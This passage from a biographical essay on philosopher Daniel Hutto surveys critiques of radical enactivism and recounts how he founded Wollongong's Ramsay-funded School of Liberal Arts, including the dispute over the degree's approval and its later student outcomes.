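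In *Evolving Enactivism*, Hutto and Myin reply that the Hard Problem arises for people who think that content already exists in the world, or in the brain, before any social practice does. Their own account doesn't assume this. They also defend a "relaxed" naturalism that draws not only on physics and neuroscience but also on anthropology, archaeology and developmental psychology, which can study how people came to use symbols and how children learn the norms for using them.

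The reply does distinguish assertion from eating with chopsticks. People ask whether what others say is true, and teach children to ask it too, but the question doesn't arise for a way of holding chopsticks, even a bad one. It is less clear why only radical enactivists may relax their naturalism. A cognitive scientist might say that representation is an established notion in the sciences of the mind, just as norms are in anthropology, and needs no further explanation either. Hutto and Myin would have to show that anthropologists can explain how norms of truth arise, not just describe people who already have them, and they acknowledge that they can't yet fill in all the details.

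### Perception, illusion and living bodies

Roberts's other main objection was about perception. A round plate on a table looks elliptical from most angles, yet people see that it is round. Sensorimotor theorists say the perceiver understands how the plate's appearance would change if she moved. Hutto and Myin reject this kind of implicit understanding, and they deny that perception attributes shapes to things. Roberts inferred that, on their view, only people with language can see a plate's real shape, which he found very hard to believe.

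He thought illusions were a problem too. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. Most philosophers would say the experience misrepresents the lines. But if basic perception is never accurate or inaccurate, it's hard to say what has gone wrong.

Some of Myin's other work suggests an answer. Froese quotes a 2014 chapter by Myin and Jan Degenaar, who held that dreams and visual imagery depend mostly on how past interactions have attuned a person to the world. Something similar could explain why the lines look unequal, and a person would be mistaken only if she judged them to be unequal. This works less well for an animal, which makes no such judgement, so its error would have to be a response that fails. Hutto has also used illusions against the rival theory that the brain perceives by predicting its sensory input and correcting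 its errors. *Predictive Processing and Some Disillusions about Illusions* (2022) argues that this theory can't explain the Müller-Lyer illusion either. Even if that is right, it doesn't answer Roberts.

Froese agreed with Hutto and Myin that basic minds don't represent the world, but he belongs to another branch of enactivism, autopoietic enactivism, which ties mind to life. Autopoietic enactivists think things matter to organisms because they must constantly rebuild themselves to stay alive. Froese complained that Hutto and Myin describe animals as pursuing their interests without explaining what an interest is. They treat insects and simple robots in much the same way, although a robot doesn't have to keep itself alive. He also argued that a history of natural selection can't explain how an organism responds to its surroundings now.

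Hutto and Myin also had doubts about the autopoietic view. Its supporters say that even the simplest organisms "make sense" of their surroundings, and Hutto and Myin thought this credited bacteria with the power to interpret. In 2017 they argued that the two approaches could become allies if autopoietic enactivists gave up such language. Evan Thompson, a leading autopoietic enactivist, was unconvinced, and Hutto and Myin acknowledged in a blog post that his 2018 review was "pretty negative" about what the book had achieved. On selection, the two sides may be answering different questions. The history of selection explains why flies matter to frogs, and a description of the frog's body and nervous system explains how it catches one today. But Froese is right that neither explains why a frog has interests and a robot doesn't, if that is so.

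Rodney Brooks's robots find their way around obstacles by reacting directly to what they sense, without building an internal map. Hutto and Myin cite them as evidence that intelligent behaviour doesn't require representations. In *Debunking enactivism*, Matthen (2014) doubted that such simple machines are good models of animals with several senses. He also argued that an account of choice needs representations that interact with one another, and that Hutto and Myin can't distinguish thinking from other bodily engagements, such as wrestling with an opponent.

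In *The hard problem of content and why we should solve it*, Neumann (2026) makes a more limited objection. She accepts that Brooks's robots show cognition without content, but argues that this kind of cognition has limits that only content can overcome. Hutto and Myin could agree if only human beings get past these limits, but it would be a problem for their view if animals without language do too.

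### Noë on experience and presence

Radical enactivists had criticized Noë since 2005, and he replied at length in 2021. For him, the central fact about the mind is presence, the way the world shows up for us. When we look at a tomato, we have a sense of its far side, although we can't see it. He explains this by our practical knowledge that moving would bring the far side into view. Animals have such knowledge too, because it doesn't depend on language.

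Noë argued that radical enactivism leaves animals with no world to experience. Hutto and Myin write that organisms are "set up to be set off" by things around them, which Noë thought made an animal sound like a machine with triggers. They also say that basic experience doesn't refer to anything. Noë took this to mean that an animal can't learn by sight or smell where a predator is.

Noë thought Hutto and Myin had made a bad inference. They claim that there are no representations inside an animal's head and conclude that its experience has no content. That follows only if such representations are the only possible source of content. But enactivists are supposed to reject the idea that everything mental happens in the head. Noë therefore accused Hutto and Myin of being less radical than they claim.

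Hutto and Myin replied to Noë in *Re-affirming experience, presence, and the world* (2021), where they denied that radical enactivism rejects any of the three things in the title, set out what it does claim about them, and compared it with Noë's theory. The passages that Noë quotes support their denial. The 2013 book describes basic perception as "phenomenally charged and intentionally directed", meaning that there is something it is like to perceive and that perception is directed at things in the world. On their view, an animal can see a predator and run from it without being in any state that is true or false.

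Noë's point about the inference is harder to dismiss, but the inference isn't Hutto and Myin's only argument. The Hard Problem applies to experience directly, since a naturalist has to explain what makes an experience accurate, wherever its content is supposed to come from. This would probably not trouble Noë, who doesn't think the methods of natural science are the only way to understand the mind and who avoids the word "content". His best remaining complaint, which Roberts and Froese also made, is that Hutto and Myin explain what basic experience lacks much better than they explain what it is like.

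### The kink between basic and contentful minds

Hutto and Myin say that minds with content differ "in kind, not just degree" from minds without it. They call this difference a "kink". A kinked line changes direction without a gap. Similarly, they think that human minds evolved from animal minds without a break but gained abilities of a new kind.

The Wittgenstein scholar Danièle Moyal-Sharrock (2019) accepted the continuity but rejected the kink, arguing in *From Deed to Word* that language is a further extension of action. She drew on the philosopher John Canfield, who kept a diary of how his daughter learned to talk. An infant's arms go up when someone lifts it. Later it raises them to ask to be picked up, and later still it says "up". Each step is small, and the word serves the same purpose as the gesture it replaces.

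She also thought that other animals already have content. In the book version of *From Deed to Word*, she pointed out that vervet monkeys have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes, and that a call doesn't resemble the animal it warns of. Small male fall field crickets produce courtship calls that make them seem larger than they are. She argued that if this is deception, animals can misrepresent the world.

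*Keeping cognition kinky* (2025), Hutto's reply, maintains that there are two kinks. Creatures capable of fully contentful thought and speech differ in important ways from those that aren't, and this difference needs a special explanation beyond earlier forms of cognition becoming more elaborate.

Radical enactivists reply that a monkey's alarm call may be specific to leopards without describing anything as a leopard. The monkeys need the call to get them away from predators, and they never ask whether it was true. A toddler who copies a chess player's winning move hasn't checkmated anyone, because the toddler isn't playing chess. Likewise, a monkey's call isn't a true or false statement, because monkeys have no practice of making and checking statements. The small cricket can take advantage of a correlation between calls and body size without lying.

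This answer makes part of the disagreement a matter of definition. If content requires a practice of checking what others say, then vervet monkeys don't have it, and further observation of their calls alone won't change that. But Canfield's example doesn't help Moyal-Sharrock as much as it seems to, because a child who says "up" is making a request, and requests aren't true or false. To remove the kink, Moyal-Sharrock would have to show the same smooth progress from requests to claims that adults can correct, such as "the cat is on the mat".

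Hutto and Myin both spoke at the *UOW Expanding Minds WIP Workshop* at the University of Wollongong on 26 and 27 February 2026. According to the programme (Walsh 2026), Hutto's talk was "Getting Cognition Right: A Sketch of a Proposal" and Myin's was "Smart Animals Without Content". On the second day, Myin's Antwerp colleague Marco Facchin gave a talk called "Explaining the Illusion of Content".

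## The School of Liberal Arts at Wollongong and his present role

Since 2019, Hutto has led the School of Liberal Arts, a small school at the University of Wollongong where undergraduates study classic works of philosophy, literature and art. A private donor funds the school. Its first degree, the Bachelor of Arts in Western Civilisation, caused a dispute that reached the Supreme Court of New South Wales.

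### Posts at Wollongong

Hutto moved to Australia in 2013. According to Leiter Reports' *Hertfordshire's Hutto to take up Professorial post at Wollongong*, his post at Wollongong began in 2014, and he kept a quarter-time appointment at Hertfordshire. His University of Wollongong profile lists him as Senior Professor of Philosophical Psychology from 2014. The university reappointed him in 2018 and 2023, and he became Chair Professor of Philosophical Psychology in 2026.

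He has also served on the College of Experts of the Australian Research Council, which awards government research grants. His first term ran from 2016 to 2018, and he returned in 2023. Terms normally last three years, but the council asked him to stay on for 2026, and according to his profile, he will now serve until the end of 2027. He has sometimes chaired its panels for the humanities and creative arts. In 2017, he helped the Australasian Association of Philosophy introduce undergraduate membership.

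### The Ramsay money

Paul Ramsay, who made a fortune from private hospitals, died in 2014 and left part of his estate to pay for university courses in Western civilisation. The Ramsay Centre for Western Civilisation manages the bequest. Brian Martin writes in *What's the story with Ramsay?* that the model was the American "great books" degree, in which small classes read and discuss famous works. Martin, a retired Wollongong academic, attended the staff meetings about the degree and gives both sides of the argument.

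The Centre's board included two former conservative prime ministers, John Howard and Tony Abbott. In 2018, Abbott wrote in the magazine *Quadrant* that the Centre was "in favour" of Western civilisation and that its staff would help decide what universities taught and whom they hired. The Australian National University broke off negotiations that year, citing threats to its autonomy. Staff and students at the universities of Sydney and Queensland also campaigned against a deal.

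Wollongong had been preparing its own bid since late 2017, with Hutto in charge. The University of Wollongong's *Origins & Reception* (2019) puts the resulting gift at more than A$50 million over eight years. It would pay for ten academics, including Hutto, and two professional staff. Thirty new students a year would receive annual scholarships of $27,000. Martin describes it as the largest private gift an Australian university had ever received for a humanities programme.

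The faculty needed the money. Theo Farrell, its executive dean, told staff that fewer students were enrolling in arts degrees across the state. The Ramsay students would also have to take a major or a second degree, probably in the same faculty, and he expected few of them to drop out.

### What Hutto designed

The degree has sixteen core subjects. Some cover a period, such as ancient Greece or the Enlightenment, and others cover a philosophical question. Hutto borrowed from five existing programmes, including those at Zaytuna College, a Muslim liberal arts college in California, and Yale-NUS College in Singapore. He described his version as philosophical "through and through" and said it would relate Western works to other traditions. One third-year subject ends with the question of how far Wittgenstein's later work breaks with his earliest writings, a question Hutto had written a book about.

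The University of Wollongong's *UOW Ramsay 2025 Annual Report* lists readings for each subject. Students read Aristotle's ethics alongside the *Analects* of Confucius, and the Bible alongside the Qur'an. The subject on the rise of science includes the *Optics* of Ibn al-Haytham, and the one on wisdom and reason includes the Buddhist philosopher Nāgārjuna. The readings also include critics of Western society, such as Marx, W. E. B. Du Bois and Simone de Beauvoir.

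Still, the non-Western part looks smaller than Hutto had promised. In 2019, he told staff that about half the subjects would involve texts from other cultures, but only four of the sixteen lists include one. He also said the course would consider Indigenous thought about the self and the environment, but none of the lists includes an Indigenous Australian text. The lists give only selected readings, so lecturers may cover more.

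*Origins & Reception* prints endorsements of the curriculum from seventeen academics, including Ruth Millikan and Shaun Gallagher. The most useful comes from Sonia Sikka of the University of Ottawa, who is usually sceptical of such degrees but praised this one for questioning the idea that the West is a single tradition cut off from others. But the university chose which endorsements to print, Gallagher held a fellowship in the new school, and two of the seventeen worked for the Ramsay Centre.

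### How he defended it

Sian Powell, in *Ramsay Centre rollout on course at Wollongong University*, an interview for *The Australian*, quotes a 2017 email in which Hutto already acknowledged concerns about the Ramsay Centre's "questionable political agenda", the long-term finances and the fit with the university's liberal values. He thought Wollongong could bid anyway, because teaching the best of Western thought could complement its work on other traditions.

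He told Powell that the curriculum had stayed close to the ideas in that email. He had dealt mainly with two of the Centre's literature academics, Simon Haines and Stephen McInerney, and one of their few suggestions was to add more women writers to a subject. He said he was getting no extra pay and could go back to his job as associate dean if he changed his mind. Martin adds that Hutto planned to have the first students spend part of their opening week debating the controversy over their degree.

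### What staff objected to

Many critics objected to the idea of a degree in Western civilisation. Martin explains that "civilisation" is a term of praise, so the title suggested to some scholars that the course would celebrate Europe's achievements and pass over colonialism. The philosopher Bryan Van Norden, commenting on Daily Nous' *Wollongong Receives AU$50 Million for Philosophy-Based Degree Program* (2019), wrote that a degree solely on the Western tradition was at best extremely naive about how ideas of Western superiority work in the world. In SBS's *Western Civilisation degree arrives at UOW amidst lean investment in Indigenous Studies* (2018), an Indigenous graduate who had taught Indigenous Studies at Wollongong complained that the university had made the deal without consultation while spending little on Indigenous Studies.

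The harshest attack came just after a right-wing terrorist murdered worshippers at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in March 2019. According to Campus Morning Mail's *Ramsay degree debate back on at Uni Wollongong*, the arts academic Anthony Ashbolt wrote an open letter asking members of the academic senate to "connect certain dots" between the massacre and the degree. The suggested link was unfair, since the curriculum included the Qur'an and Du Bois. Van Norden's objection is also partly wrong about Hutto's design, because the degree was never solely about the West, but it does apply to the balance of the reading lists.

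Hutto could do little about the degree's title. In *Ramsay Centre*, Farrell told Powell that the donor's terms required the name "Western civilisation" and a great-books course in the North American style, and that the Centre had no final veto over the curriculum. So the Centre influenced the degree mostly by deciding in advance what kind it would pay for.

Staff also worried that the Centre's two academics would sit on the committees that hired the new lecturers. Farrell replied that up to six Wollongong academics would sit on each committee and could outvote them. But he said that such committees usually work by consensus, which would give the Centre's representatives more influence than their two votes alone. He had found them mainly interested in hiring good teachers.

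Access to classes was also contentious. According to Times Higher Education's *Wollongong clarifies Ramsay sway over Western civilisation course* (2019), the university and the Centre amended their agreement in January 2019 to clarify when the Centre's representatives could visit. Hutto told Powell that board members had no right to visit the school, and that the Centre's academics could come only at his invitation and not to assess the course. Abbott did attend a dinner with the students in 2022, as the University of Wollongong (2022) reported, but the university's deputy chancellor hosted it, and attending a dinner does not amount to inspecting the course.

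The historian Diana Kelly complained that Wollongong would become "two universities within one". Ramsay students would have classes of ten or fewer, while most others sat in tutorials of twenty or thirty. Hutto answered that the money would pay for humanities academics the university couldn't otherwise afford. That was true, but the university was hiring them to teach the Ramsay degree, so the money did little for students in other degrees.

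### How the university approved the degree

The university signed the agreement on 14 December 2018 and announced it three days later, when many academics had already left for the summer. Kelly learned of it from the newspapers, then found an email the vice-chancellor had sent at 12:03 a.m. Farrell denied any secrecy, saying he had consulted colleagues in July and August 2017. But that was before the Centre's formal call for bids, so those colleagues could not have commented on the agreement itself.

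In January 2019, the vice-chancellor, Paul Wellings, approved the degree through a "fast-track" procedure, which allows approvals between meetings of the academic senate. The university said it had to meet a deadline for listing the course. Georgine Clarsen, president of the staff union's Wollongong branch, argued that the procedure was meant for small changes to existing courses. On 20 March, the senate voted 28 to 16 to object to the use of the procedure, according to Times Higher Education's *Wollongong senate attacks Ramsay Centre approval process* (2019). The university replied that the vote had no direct effect on the partnership.

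The union went to the Supreme Court on 10 April to have the approval overturned. Two days later, the university's governing council sided with Wellings, as Times Higher Education's *Western civilisation courses prompt Australian revolts* (2019) reported. On 21 June, the council itself approved the degree, using its legal power to provide courses. The University of Wollongong (2019) said this would remove any uncertainty about the degree starting in 2020. Mehreen Faruqi, education spokeswoman for the Australian Greens, called the move "outrageous" in Times Higher Education's *Wollongong council pulls rank to OK Western civilisation course* (2019).

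The council's decision made the lawsuit largely pointless. Campus Morning Mail's *Short of Vandal hordes sweeping down the Bulli Pass western civ study* reported the following month that the union had withdrawn it, so the court never decided whether Wellings had used the fast-track procedure properly. The critics had a stronger case on process than on content. Wollongong's managers had seen how open debate affected the Centre's plans elsewhere, and they finished negotiating before their own staff could debate the plan.

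### The school since 2020

The school's first students arrived in 2020. Hutto's university profile dates his headship from 2021, but he had already signed *Origins & Reception* as head of school in February 2019. In January 2020, Leiter Reports' *A new "School of Liberal Arts" at U of Wollongong* also described him as its leader. The 2021 date may reflect a reorganisation, since the profile lists the school under a faculty whose name differs from that of its original faculty.

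By the end of 2025, 182 students had started the degree and only 15 had left without finishing, much as Farrell had predicted. The University of Wollongong reports that graduates of the degree won three of the university's eight medals that year. Students on the degree had an average mark of 81, compared with 71 across the university. However, they needed an admission rank in roughly the top tenth of their age group, and most had also won a scholarship through an essay and an interview. They would probably have done well on other degrees too, so it is hard to tell from these results how much the teaching adds.

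Only one of the 30 students who started the degree in 2025 had no scholarship, and most years were similar. Twenty of that year's scholarship holders came from private schools and eight from public ones. According to the university's figures, the scholarship holders since 2020 have included one First Nations student.

The Ramsay Centre renewed its funding in 2025. According to Future Campus' *Western Civ Not Falling at Wollongong*, the new agreement supports 30 scholarships worth $60,000 each over three years, less per year than the original $27,000. The school also planned a Liberal Arts Major for 2026, open to students across the university, and lowered the degree's minimum admission rank from 90 to 85. The major should give a better idea of how many students want this kind of education without a scholarship. It also partly answers Kelly, although the university cut other humanities courses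 in the same year.

The school has also strengthened philosophy at Wollongong. Its ten academics include several philosophers of cognitive science, and Gallagher holds an honorary professorship there. Staff consulted for a 2025 review of the degrees praised the small classes but wanted better job security. Some students asked that year for more women and contemporary authors, and the school said it was broadening the readings as it developed the new major.

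### Current work

Hutto has continued to publish while running the school. The 2025 papers on his PhilPeople page include *Enacting Phronesis*, an article in *Mind and Society* about enactivist ethics. "Phronesis" is Aristotle's word for practical wisdom, the ability to judge well what to do in a particular situation. Other enactivists had already written about ethics, but the paper returns to basics instead of surveying their proposals.

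*Metaphors of Mind: Knowing Their Uses and Limitations* came out the same year in *Analysis* as a critical notice, a long review with its own argument. Hutto returned to metaphor in his 2026 reply to Weinrabe and Murphy about scaffolding and plumbing. He also updated his Stanford Encyclopedia entry on folk psychology in 2025.

Some of Hutto's recent work as head of school has concerned artificial intelligence. All six cases of suspected academic misconduct that the school handled in 2025 involved generative AI. That December, Hutto organised a staff day largely about its use in higher education, and the school planned to have students discuss the subject philosophically in its introductory course. *UOW Liberating Conversations Series Launch* (Walsh, 2026) announced a public seminar by Hutto, "Thinking about and with AI", for 1 April 2026.
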